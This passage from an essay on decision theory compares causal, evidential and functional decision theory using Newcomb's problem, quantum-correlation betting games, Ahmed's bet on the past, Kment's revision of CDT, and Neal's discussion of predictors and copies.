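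Raising the mark above Alice's causal expectation of F is not enough to stop her playing. Take ε = 0.01, which gives a causal expectation of about 2.820, and suppose Bob moves the mark from 2.8 to 2.825. With ten million pairs of particles, chance variation is small enough that F will almost always pass it. Alice's prize still depends on whether F passes the mark, not on its average. She gives probability 0.99 to explanations on which F will be about 2.828 and 0.01 to explanations on which it will be about 2. Her causal chance of winning is therefore 0.99, which makes playing worth $990,000 to her, so she plays.

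Bob has to change the sure payment. The causal Alice declines to play when it exceeds (1 − ε) × $1,000,000. If ε is 0.01 and Bob offers $995,000 to stay out, she would accept, while an evidential Alice who is practically certain of winning would still play. With the original $1,000, the causal Alice declines only if ε is above 0.999.

So Cavalcanti is right that any nonzero ε allows a game in which the two reasoners part ways, but the disagreement costs the causal Alice very little when ε is small. By declining she gives up at most ε × $1,000,000 in expected winnings, which is a dollar if she gives the limiting explanations one chance in a million. (His average would settle the question if Bob paid in proportion to F, though he would still need to choose the sure payment carefully.)

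More experiments won't reduce ε, because all four explanations predict the same results. Cavalcanti sees a benefit in this, because causal reasoners with different views about the causes behind quantum mechanics would accept different bets, which would reveal beliefs that no experiment can test. This still works with the payment corrected, because the smallest sure sum that keeps Alice out of the game is (1 − ε) million dollars.

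A referee objected that people may ignore absurdly unlikely hypotheses, such as that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti answered that this one does not affect tea drinkers' decisions because an equally arbitrary hypothesis, that *not* drinking the tea will destroy the universe, cancels it out. Superdeterminism has more in its favour and no opposite hypothesis to cancel it. The reply is fair, but when the sure payment is $1,000, superdeterminism does not affect Alice's decision either.

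Her probability r of using a particular list of measurements matters here too. If superdeterminism is true, the hidden variables match whatever list she is going to use. If ε is entirely her probability for superdeterminism, her causal chance of winning with a given list is about (1 − ε) + εr. Once she has settled on that list, r is close to 1, so her chance of winning is too, and she would turn down even $995,000. As in the marble game, she can settle on playing or on staying out.

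### Devices with three settings

In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014), Arif Ahmed and Adam Caulton built a different case against CDT from the same physics. They use two devices, each with settings 1, 2 and 3 and an output of "yes" or "no". Each device on its own outputs "yes" half the time. Their outputs always agree when the devices are on the same setting, and agree 25% of the time when the settings differ. Entangled particles behave this way, and Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (EPR) drew attention to such correlations in 1935.

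The 25% agreement rate on different settings is as strange as an F of 2.83. Suppose each pair of particles carries instructions that fix an answer for each setting. Both particles must carry the same answers, because their outputs always agree when the settings are the same. At least two of the three yes-or-no answers must be the same, so at least one of the setting combinations 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 gives matching outputs. If the settings were independent of the instructions, outputs on different settings would agree at least a third of the time.

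A bookmaker offers a causal reasoner who believes in superdeterminism a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if the outputs agree for two different settings of her choice. An evidential reasoner would value the ticket at 25 cents and decline. The causal reasoner thinks the particles already carry instructions that she can't affect, so her causal probabilities of agreement for the three possible pairs of settings must add up to at least 1. At least one of them is therefore a third or more. She values a ticket on that pair at 33 cents or more, buys it, and loses 5 cents on average.

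Deliberation could lead her to play the marble game, but it can't get her out of this losing bet. If she settles on 1–2, she expects agreement there only 25% of the time. The chances of agreement for the other two combinations then add up to at least 75%, so one of them looks even better than 1–2 did before, and she wants to switch. Nor can she settle on declining, since some combination always looks worth buying.

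Ahmed and Caulton also target people who reject instructions and say that the outputs just match, with no causal link between them. They offer a bet that the devices will agree at the *same* setting, which wins 40 cents if the devices agree and loses 60 cents if they differ. The devices always agree at the same setting, so the bet always wins. But if a causal reasoner treats the outputs as independent coin tosses because neither causes the other, she gives agreement a probability of only a half. She then calculates an expected loss of 10 cents and refuses the bet. Ahmed and Caulton claim that CDT and the evidence conflict under three of eight possible explanations of such experiments. They concede that there is no such conflict under the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result occurs in some branch of reality.

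They also think Cavalcanti's own argument is invalid. He treats Charlie's choices the same way as Alice's, although from Alice's point of view Charlie's choices are part of the state of the world. She can't influence them, but CDT allows her to count on a correlation between them and the boxes.

In the guessing-box model, Bob's formula treats the two players symmetrically, so a maker who guessed only Charlie's presses, with 71% accuracy, would also produce an F of 2.83. If Charlie presses his buttons whether or not Alice plays, a causal Alice facing this maker should play, because the match doesn't depend on anything she does. This objection to Cavalcanti's argument fails if the maker guesses only Alice's presses, because Charlie's presses then carry no information about the boxes. If the maker guesses both players' presses, the limit of 2 no longer follows. So Cavalcanti's argument needs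 hidden states correlated with Alice's choices alone, and his four explanations don't guarantee that. Ahmed and Caulton avoid the problem by having one agent choose both settings.

### Lawlike correlations

William Harper, who helped develop the version of CDT that uses conditionals, rejects this whole line of attack. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper argue that causal reasoners need to know how outcomes depend on acts. Causes are usually the best guide to that, but causal reasoners never needed them in any deep sense. Quantum mechanics has revealed correlations that follow from the laws of physics and may have no causal explanation. A causal reasoner should set her probabilities by those laws, as everybody else does.

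Koberinski and colleagues conclude that an experiment like Cavalcanti's is not a Newcomb problem, because the agent's act is neither evidence about the outcomes nor a cause of them. The two scores then reduce to the same formula, and both kinds of reasoner bet on 2.83.

They accuse Ahmed and Caulton of forcing causal reasoners to contradict themselves. Someone who says that the outputs are correlated without a cause has already denied that they are statistically independent. Ahmed and Caulton then require her to treat the outputs as independent because neither causes the other. An evidential reasoner who accepted that requirement would also bet against the evidence, so CDT cannot be at fault.

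Ahmed and Caulton had tried to preempt this objection by suggesting that the chances relevant to CDT might vary from one run to the next, so that they satisfy Bell's limit in each run without matching the long-run frequencies. But Koberinski and colleagues point out that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. If the limit holds in every run, it also holds for the average over runs, as long as the runs with a given pair of settings are a fair sample.

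That seems right for acausal correlations, and it removes them from Cavalcanti's ε. It doesn't work for superdeterminism, which denies that the runs are a fair sample. If the hidden variables are correlated with her settings, choosing a setting *is* evidence about something she can't influence. Koberinski and colleagues dismiss Ahmed and Caulton's example of this by citing a theorem of Bell, Kochen and Specker, which shows that one cannot consistently assign fixed results to every possible quantum measurement. But Ahmed and Caulton's devices have only three settings, so it is easy to assign a fixed answer to each. If those answers can depend on which settings the agent will choose, it is also easy to reproduce the 25% figure.

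A causal reasoner also can't use every correlation that follows from the laws. Koberinski and colleagues defend taking both boxes in a small Newcomb problem. An open box holds $50, and a personality test from two days ago decides whether a closed box holds $1,000. The tester is right at least 60% of the time. If the laws of nature fix both the test result and the choice, that correlation is lawlike too, and using it would mean taking one box. They therefore need a way to distinguish this case from the quantum one. The best candidate in their paper is that common causes can't fully account for quantum correlations, whereas the agent's personality is a common cause of the test result and her choice. Superdeterminism also explains its correlations by a common cause, so by this standard it should be treated like the boxes.

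### A bet on the past

Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a simpler example that doesn't need quantum mechanics. Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and Suzie has to choose between two bets on P. P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to make her take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
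| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie believes that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and that she is still free to choose. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But P is about the past, which she can't affect. If c is her probability for P, the causal score is 11c − 1 for Bet 1 and 11c − 10 for Bet 2. Bet 1 scores higher whatever the value of c, so a causal reasoner takes it and loses $1.

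Settling on one bet changes c but not the $9 gap between the scores, so deliberational CDT gives the same answer. The argument for Bet 1 is a dominance argument, like the one for taking both boxes. Yet Ahmed reports that everybody he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causal theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1.

One could deny it by crossing out the $10 win and the $10 loss, since Suzie knows that neither can happen. Ahmed replies that a causal reasoner isn't entitled to do so. Before choosing, Suzie gives P some probability, and she has to keep that probability when she considers Bet 1, because taking Bet 1 would not change the past. One could also deny it by saying that her act does influence the past. Ahmed answers that, in that case, everything anyone does influences the distant past.

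Giving up determinism doesn't get rid of the problem either. Suppose the laws only make some fact about the past 20% likely if Suzie takes the first of two bets and 80% likely if she takes the second. The first bet wins $3 if the fact holds and loses $1 if it doesn't. The second wins $1 if the fact holds and loses $3 if it doesn't. A causal reasoner prefers the first bet because it leaves her $2 better off whether or not the fact holds, even though it loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents.

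Elga (2021), who is himself drawn to CDT, shows in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that the problem extends beyond a single bet. He proves that nobody who is more than 50% confident in a particular set of deterministic laws can hold both the past and those laws fixed while considering what to do. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to raise her hand, and let H be the claim that the past, given those laws, leads to her raising it. If she supposes that she raises it, the laws can be true only if H is true, so they can't be more probable than H. If she supposes that she keeps it down, they can be true only if H is false, so they can't be more probable than not-H. If the probabilities of H and the laws must stay the same whichever act she supposes, the laws have a probability of at most one half.

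Either CDT or an assumption that conflicts with it therefore has to be revised. Fusco tries to save CDT by arguing that the agent need not have the same probabilities in a bet on the laws as in a Newcomb problem about the past, because her deliberation changes them. Boris Kment instead revises CDT.

### Which acts the past allows

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, keeps the idea that an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision does not affect, including the past and the laws. He adds that she should score each act on the assumption that these fixed facts allow it. When Suzie considers Bet 1, she assumes a past that allows it. Given determinism, P is false in such a past, so Bet 1 scores −$1. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 scores $1, so she takes it.

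If an agent is certain that the facts beyond her influence determine her act, Kment's rule gives the evidential score. Those facts then allow an act only if she performs it, so assuming that they allow it amounts to assuming that she performs it. If she is certain that they leave every option open, assuming that they allow an act gives her no new information, and the rule gives the causal score. Between these extremes, the score is a weighted average of the evidential and causal scores.

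James Joyce defends the ordinary causal answer in a variant of Ahmed's case where the agent is very confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. He argues that she faces no real choice if determinism is true, so she should consider only the possibility that it is false. Kment replies with another bet, in which one option wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other option loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone nearly certain of determinism should take the second option, which seems absurd.

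Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain would break the laws. That works for Suzie, but Kment adds a coin that landed tails with probability 0.6. In this version, raising her hand wins $1 if the past determined that she would keep it down *or* the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if the past determined that she would keep it down *and* the coin landed tails. Each act could lawfully win or lose, so the proposal ignores no outcome and favours raising the hand. Yet people who raise it win only 40% of the time, while people who keep it down win 60%.

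Kment's own rule is awkward in Newcomb's problem because its advice can depend on whether a chance is 0.9999 or 1. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 without determining it, taking one box scores $500,000 and taking two scores $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past determines her act, the scores change to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Kment answers, consistently, that her probability for the million, on the assumption that the past allows a given act, really does change that abruptly.

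In the marble game, his rule makes Alice much readier to play. Suppose that she gives a probability of only 0.0001 to playing the alternating list, so that its ordinary causal score is $100. Suppose too that she is 99% confident that the past determines her presses. She now assumes that the past allows the alternating list. If the past determines her presses, it allows that list with probability 0.0001; if it doesn't, it certainly allows it. The evidential score therefore gets a weight of

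(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

and playing is worth about $9,900, so she turns down the $1,000.

The rule also weakens Cavalcanti's argument from small doubts. If superdeterminism is true because the past determines both Alice's measurements and the hidden variables, she should use the evidential score for that possibility. She then expects to win whether that explanation or the nonlocal one is true, so Bob's offer of $995,000 no longer tempts her, even though she still gives superdeterminism a probability of 0.01.

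## How the predictor gets its information, and whether the agent could be the copy

Alice could work out the evidential and causal scores from probabilities alone, without knowing how the maker of the marble boxes arrives at his guesses. But his method matters when she thinks about herself. If he relied on one of her habits, she may know the habit too and be able to infer his guesses before she presses anything. If he ran a copy of her, she has to consider whether she is the copy.

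### Traits, copies and common causes

Some predictors rely on a *trait* that tends to accompany a choice. The personality tester in Koberinski and colleagues' small Newcomb problem only needs to know how people with similar test answers have chosen, and doesn't follow the agent's reasoning about the boxes. The maker of the marble boxes could do the same with a record of the patterns Alice has pressed in other games.

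Other predictors run the agent's reasoning in advance. Cavalcanti sees no mystery in doing this to a computer program, since one can start another copy with the same inputs and see what it does. Doing it to Alice would take a simulation of her detailed enough to go through the same thoughts, and a simulation of the room she is in.

A choice can also match the thing the agent cares about without any predictor, when a hidden *common cause* influences both. Fred's gene is one such cause, and superdeterminism explains the particle experiments by positing another. Personality is also a common cause, influencing both the test score and the choice, but a tester can use only the traits that show up in his test, and the agent may be able to see those traits in herself.

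### A predictor who could exist

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a predictor that a rich, unscrupulous person could set up today. He is answering Arif Ahmed, who has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face.

This predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as education, height and brain volume, and finds out how often the people in each category take one box. It can't rely on asking them, because people may act differently when the money is real. So it first runs sham sessions, in which it falsely tells a sample of people that it has a certain accuracy and bribes others to vouch for the claim. If the choices it observes would allow that accuracy, it can begin the genuine sessions. If not, it runs more sham sessions and claims a lower accuracy.

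Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that forecasts the more common choice in each group would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it can forecast one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one. Its accuracy is then 77% for both, above the 50.05% that an evidential reasoner needs to take one box.

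Neal also discusses an experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but the experimenters later found a simple rule, based on those answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since the experimenters chose it to fit the same 40 people.

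### What the agent knows about her own motives

Philosophers use the name *tickle defence* for the reply that Fred already knows he likes smoking. The tickle is the craving he feels. According to Cavalcanti, Terence Horgan first proposed the defence in 1981, and Ellery Eells and Huw Price later gave more sophisticated versions.

A simple story fits Fred's figures. Everyone who smokes has the craving, and so does one non-smoker in ten. A fifth of the people with the craving have the gene, and nobody else does. That gives the gene to 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, as before. But once Fred notices his craving, his probability of having the gene is 0.2 whether he smokes or not, and his evidential scores are

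EU(smoke) = 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19

EU(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

Smoking now scores higher by 1, the same margin as in the causal score. Eells argues more generally that a common cause affects a rational person's choice through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows what those are, she learns nothing more about the cause from her choice.

The same reasoning can work against a predictor. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The story makes fun of the contestant for taking both boxes and going home with $1,000. But she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. An evidential reasoner in her place would also take both boxes.

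The defence fails when the predictor used something the agent can't see in herself, such as her brain volume. Neal shows that if she doesn't know her category, and knows nothing else that sets her apart, her choice remains evidence at full strength. Someone facing a 90% accurate predictor may still suspect that she is one of the exceptions, but that is harder to believe when the accuracy is 99.99%. Cavalcanti argues that with entangled particles she can't know the hidden variables even in principle, because knowing them would let her send signals faster than light.

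In the marble game, self-knowledge changes the causal reasoner's mind about whether to play. Suppose Alice learns that the maker relied on her old habit of alternating colours, so that about 71% of his guesses follow the alternating list whatever she does now. Her presses no longer give her evidence about the guesses, and her two scores agree, as they should according to the tickle defence. Both scores favour playing, because her causal chance of winning if she alternates is over 0.999.

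### A gene for a way of deciding

A common cause might also influence how people decide rather than what they want. Horgan admitted that a gene could incline people to choose smoking when they face this very problem, and that his defence would then fail. He thought that in that case Fred should give up smoking, even though doing so would not cause the good outcome.

Eells ruled the case out because he assumed that all rational people use the same decision rule. Ahmed thinks it absurd because a gene behind smoking would have to make people smoke even if they had never heard of the link with cancer, and their choice of decision theory could not explain that.

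Neal answers Ahmed by supposing that everybody knows about the link and wants to smoke. Smokers can then differ from non-smokers only in how they decide. Neal says Eells's assumption fits badly with a debate in which careful people have disagreed for decades, since at least some of them must be mistaken. Neal seems right that the case is possible. Fred may notice which arguments attract him, but he can still change his mind, and the gene is correlated with his final choice.

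Unlike Horgan, Neal thinks that Fred should smoke. He asks whether Fred should pay a small fee to find out if he has the gene. An evidential Fred would smoke after either result, because by then his choice would carry no further news. If only evidential reasoners would pay, paying is itself a sign that he lacks the gene. On the earlier figures he has a 2% chance of having it, so he expects

0.02 × (−99) + 0.98 × 1 = −1

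minus the fee. Abstaining without the test scores −2, so he would pay up to one unit for a result that makes no difference to what he does next. Neal finds this clearly irrational. Ahmed's reply to a similar argument by John Pollock is that the agent faces a different problem after the test, since her act was a sign of something before it and no longer is. The reply is consistent, but it leaves evidential reasoners paying to remove a correlation.

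### One prediction for everybody

Neal thinks taking both boxes is the right choice with his category-based predictor. To make the causal answer easier to accept, he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone.

Take the adults of Toronto. The predictor knows what share of them would take one box, and tells each participant truthfully that it is either 80% or 20%. If it is 80%, everybody's opaque box gets the million, and if it is 20%, nobody's does. A participant who considers herself typical, and at first finds the two figures equally likely, treats her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her probability that most Torontonians would do so becomes

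(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Taking one box then has an evidential score of 800,000, compared with 201,000 for taking both. Yet the opaque boxes all have the same contents, so anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

According to Neal, predicting from categories only makes the common causes harder to trace. People in the same category may share relatives, books or a religious upbringing, and any of these could affect how they choose. He thinks that a participant who knew exactly which of these linked her choice to the prediction would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since that holds for every possible link, she should take both even without knowing which link applies.

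This last step repeats the dominance argument, so an evidential reasoner who rejected it before can reject it here. Neal expects some people to take one box even in the Toronto game. His example still weakens the idea that a good predictor must have detected something special about the agent, because the Toronto predictor knows nothing about her, and her choice is evidence only because she resembles her neighbours.

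### Could she be the copy?

Neal doubts that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time by sorting people into categories. Somebody's choice may depend on whether an old memory comes back to her, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her thoughts before filling the boxes. Neal assumes a simulation this detailed would be conscious. If so, the person deliberating can't tell whether she is the original, whose boxes are already set up, or the copy, whose choice will determine what goes into the original's opaque box.

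This is the scenario in which Neal says that CDT takes one box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either, and that in both cases she wants the original to get as much money as possible. If she is the original, leaving the open box behind costs $1,000. If she is the copy, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put in a million dollars that would otherwise not be there. So the causal score of one box is higher by

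½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

The influence runs forwards in time, from the simulation to the box. The dominance argument fails because taking both boxes is better only if she is the original. If c is the probability that she is the copy, taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000c > 1,000(1 − c), or when c is above 1/1,001.

The evidential advantage of taking one box is 999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the causal advantage, because the agent's taking one box is also a sign that her counterpart does the same. Neal argues that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, she may do best to choose at random.

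In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson presented the argument as new and asked readers to correct him if it wasn't. Neal, who published a version in 2006, names no earlier one, though he points out that Lewis came close in 1979. Lewis wrote that the ideal way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him and watch what it did, but he did not ask whether he might be the replica.

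Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor must make a copy of the chooser. In his example, the chooser remembers a summer-camp counsellor and a hidden candy bar, counts the letters in three of the names and words from that memory, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. He said that anyone who could predict this could predict everything else about her. He therefore called the prediction task "you-complete" and defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour.

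Both versions assume that the copy cares about the original's money. The copy gets nothing and presumably ceases to exist when the simulation ends. If the agent cares only about whichever of the two she is, her choice matters to her only if she is the original, and CDT again tells her to take both boxes. Neal calls such indifference bizarre in someone who is never sure that she isn't the original.

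He also concedes that one could refuse to call this Newcomb's problem, since the agent no longer knows that the prediction came before her choice. He doesn't expect anyone to simulate a human being this exactly. Quantum physics makes it impossible to copy the complete state of a brain without disturbing it, and he suspects that even small errors would make some people's copies choose differently.

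### A copy at the marble boxes

Suppose the maker of the marble boxes runs a copy of Alice and records which buttons the copy presses. He then reverses 29% of the presses at random and uses the result as his guesses, so a player who presses the same sequence of buttons as her copy gets an F of about 2.83. If the copy declines to play, he guesses by tossing coins. This set-up and the calculation below are not in Neal's paper.

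In Newcomb's problem, a copy who takes one box puts a million dollars in the original's opaque box whatever the original does. In the marble game, the copy's presses help only if the original's presses differ from them at fewer than about 1,700 boxes, and neither the copy nor the original can see what the other does.

Let m be Alice's probability that her counterpart presses the alternating list. If she is the original, alternating is worth about 1,000,000m to her and going home is worth 1,000. If she is the copy, alternating adds about 1,000,000m to what the original can expect, and going home adds nothing. With an even chance of being either, the causal advantage of alternating is

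½ × (1,000,000m − 1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000m = 1,000,000m − 500

so she plays if m is above 0.0005. Without a copy, the threshold was 0.001. Wondering whether she is the copy therefore makes little difference. If she sees no reason for her counterpart to prefer one balanced list to another, m is practically zero, and she takes the $1,000. If she is about to alternate and expects her counterpart to think as she does, m is close to 1, and she plays. CDT makes her hold her counterpart's list fixed while she considers her own, unlike functional decision theory, which uses the logical dependence between them.

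### Predicting without a copy

The main objection to the copy argument is that a predictor need not build anything like the agent. A reader of Aaronson's post pointed out that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the agent could base the choice on any memory. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited powers of thought, can base a choice on just anything about themselves. A commenter added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the person knew and accepted it.

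Neal's categories support the objection because a predictor can use them to make useful predictions without simulating anybody. Even a full simulation might have no experiences. If so, someone who is sure she is conscious would know she is the original. Neal thinks she should then treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes. A conscious simulation of her might also have different goals and not care about making her rich.

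How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor made a conscious copy who shares her goals, and that if it did, she is equally likely to be either of them. Her probability of being the copy is 0.005, and the causal score of one box is still higher by

0.005 × 1,000,000 − 0.995 × 1,000 = 4,005

She will take both boxes only if the objection lowers that 1% to below about 0.2%. Neal leaves out cases where the agent merely suspects that she is a simulation, but with a million dollars at stake, a slight suspicion is enough to keep her from taking both.

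With the personality tester, the open box holds $50 and the closed one at most $1,000. To take only the closed box, a causal reasoner would need to think there was almost a 5% chance that she was a copy in the tester's model. Having filled in a questionnaire two days ago gives her no reason to think she is a copy, so she takes both boxes.

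## Choosing the output of one's decision algorithm

Under CDT, Alice held her copy's presses fixed while she considered her own. That is an odd assumption, because the copy runs the same reasoning she does and, given the same inputs, will press whatever she presses. Functional decision theory (FDT) builds on this by having the agent choose an output for her decision algorithm and count the effects of that output wherever the algorithm runs.

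### Timeless decision theory

In 1969, Nozick asked one-boxers why dominance should be a good argument in the gene cases but a bad one in Newcomb's problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered an answer in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). His version of Fred's problem concerns chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects the throat a little. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without the gene, 8% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 11% of those who don't.

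Yudkowsky then considers a causal reasoner who can bind herself in advance. Before the predictor examines her, she would bind herself to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would not bind herself to giving up gum, because doing so would not change her genes. So the two problems differ even by causal standards, although the causal score treats them alike at the moment of choice.

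According to *timeless decision theory* (TDT), the difference is that the predictor's forecast and the agent's decision are outputs of correlated computations, while the gene is not such an output. Yudkowsky therefore adds variables for the outputs of computations to an ordinary causal diagram and represents the decision as one such output. An agent who reasons with this diagram takes one box and chews gum.

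The same test gives different results for two makers of marble boxes. If the maker is going to run a copy of Alice, she would gladly bind herself to the alternating list before he starts, because his guesses would then follow it. If he is going to consult a record of her old games, binding herself won't change the record.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares simplified the idea in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

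Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each chooses, in a separate room, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a causal reasoner defects, her twin does the same, and both leave with $1,000. A functional reasoner considers that their shared reasoning will lead them both to cooperate or both to defect. She prefers that both cooperate, so she cooperates.

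The link between the twins is *logical dependence*, which means that two processes compute the same function, so their outputs agree without either causing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure of what the other shows, even if the calculators differ in design. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are only correlated, because buying a green one instead would not have changed the color of the other. Their own, broader term, *subjunctive dependence*, also covers ordinary causation, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows.

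Many defenders of FDT add that the agent might herself be the simulation, as *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* reports. FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on this possibility, because it is the same for an agent who is certain that she is the original.

### The formula

The agent's model of the world contains a variable for the output of her own decision function. Call it D. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule is then

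FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(D = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The agent's probabilities |
| G | A graph with arrows showing which variables depend on which, causally or logically |
| x | What she has observed |
| a | A possible act |
| D | The variable for what FDT outputs, given P, G and x |
| do(D = a) | Set D to a, recalculate everything that D's arrows lead to, and leave the rest alone |
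| V | The value of the outcome to her |
| E | The average of V, weighted by the probabilities that result |
| argmaxₐ | The act that makes this average largest |

D refers to the calculation in which it appears. This is harmless because a program can contain an accurate description of itself, and the agent can represent her output with a variable before she knows its value.

In the same notation, causal decision theory is

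CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

where Act is what her body does and Obs is her observation. A causal reasoner sets the physical act and recalculates only what the act causes. A functional reasoner sets the output of the function, so everything else that computes the function changes along with her act. The formulas also treat observations differently. That makes no difference in the original Newcomb's problem or the marble game, where she sees nothing that bears on the prediction before she acts.

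### Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene

Take a predictor who models the agent's reasoning and is right 99% of the time. The agent first sets D to "one box". Her act changes to match, and so does the forecast, with a probability of 0.99. Then she sets D to "two boxes" and does the same. The scores are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and she takes one box. These are also the evidential scores.

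By the end of her deliberation she is sure that she will take one box, and so 99% sure that the million is there. This gives her no reason to switch to taking both. To evaluate switching, she has to set D to "two boxes" again, and then the million is probably not there. She believes this because the predictor worked out the output of the same function, not because her choice sends a signal into the past.

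Yudkowsky and Soares think the dominance argument is mistaken because it changes the agent's act while keeping the output of her algorithm fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 while the sum is still 7336. If she instead imagines the prediction changing with the output, switching to two boxes makes her poorer. Causal and functional reasoners each have a notion of dominance that fits their own way of imagining alternatives, so neither can use dominance to refute the other.

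For Fred, no arrow leads from D to the gene, so his scores are the same as in CDT and he smokes. He does so even if the gene inclines people towards a way of deciding, as in the case that troubled Horgan. Fred holds the gene fixed because he considers what would follow if his present algorithm gave another output, not if he had been born with another algorithm.

The calculation is more complicated if the gene changes what people want, because people with different desires run different decision functions. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a case where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone with the lesion and −$1 to anyone else. The agent cannot tell which desires she has, so her model needs two output variables, and the lesion determines which one controls her act. Suppose she is running the function of someone with the lesion, and let p be her probability of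 having it. Setting that function's output to "smoke" changes what she does only if she has the lesion, so smoking scores p × $1,000 more than abstaining.

She smokes, but she has had to evaluate her acts using desires she doesn't know she has. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. For instance, nobody in a population of evidential reasoners would smoke, so an evidential reasoner would have no correlation to worry about.

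### The marble boxes

FDT's answer in Cavalcanti's game depends on how the maker arrives at his guesses, which the rules don't specify. The calculations that follow are not in Cavalcanti's paper or in Yudkowsky and Soares's.

Suppose the maker runs a copy of Alice and reverses 29% of its presses, as before. If she sets D to the alternating list, she and the copy both alternate, and the guesses match enough of her presses that she almost always wins. Setting D to "go home" would get her $1,000, so she plays.

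The functional Alice can choose any balanced list, because on her view choosing it makes it the copy's list too. She doesn't need to favour a list beforehand, whereas the causal Alice played only if she already gave some list more than about one chance in a thousand.

That leaves her with about 10^30,100 options tied for first place. She and the copy must break the tie the same way, so the rule for breaking it has to be part of the algorithm. She can't break it by tossing a coin for each box, because the copy's coins would land differently and F would come to about 2. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) notes that the FDT paper gives no rule for breaking ties between equally good plans.

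loops also describes a case where choosing for every copy at once is no help. A thousand identical agents can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. The agents have no access to randomness, so either all of them volunteer and lose $1 each, or none does. FDT has none of them volunteer, although a single volunteer would make the other 999 rich.

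Now suppose the maker based the guesses on a trait that Alice can't identify in herself, such as her brain volume. Setting D doesn't change her brain volume, so it doesn't change the guesses, and she has no more reason to play than a causal reasoner does. The verdicts below are for 71% accuracy and no favourite list.

| Where the guesses come from | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy that runs Alice's algorithm | Plays | Takes the $1,000 | Plays |
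| A trait she can't identify in herself | Plays | Takes the $1,000 | Takes the $1,000 |
| An old habit she knows about | Plays | Plays | Plays |

If the maker reversed 40% of the copy's presses instead of 29%, F would be only 2.4, and the functional Alice would go home no matter how faithful the copy was.

She may not know which kind of maker she faces. Let m now stand for her probability that the guesses depend on her algorithm, and suppose that if they don't, she has no other way to win. Playing then scores about 1,000,000m, so she plays when

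1,000,000m > 1,000

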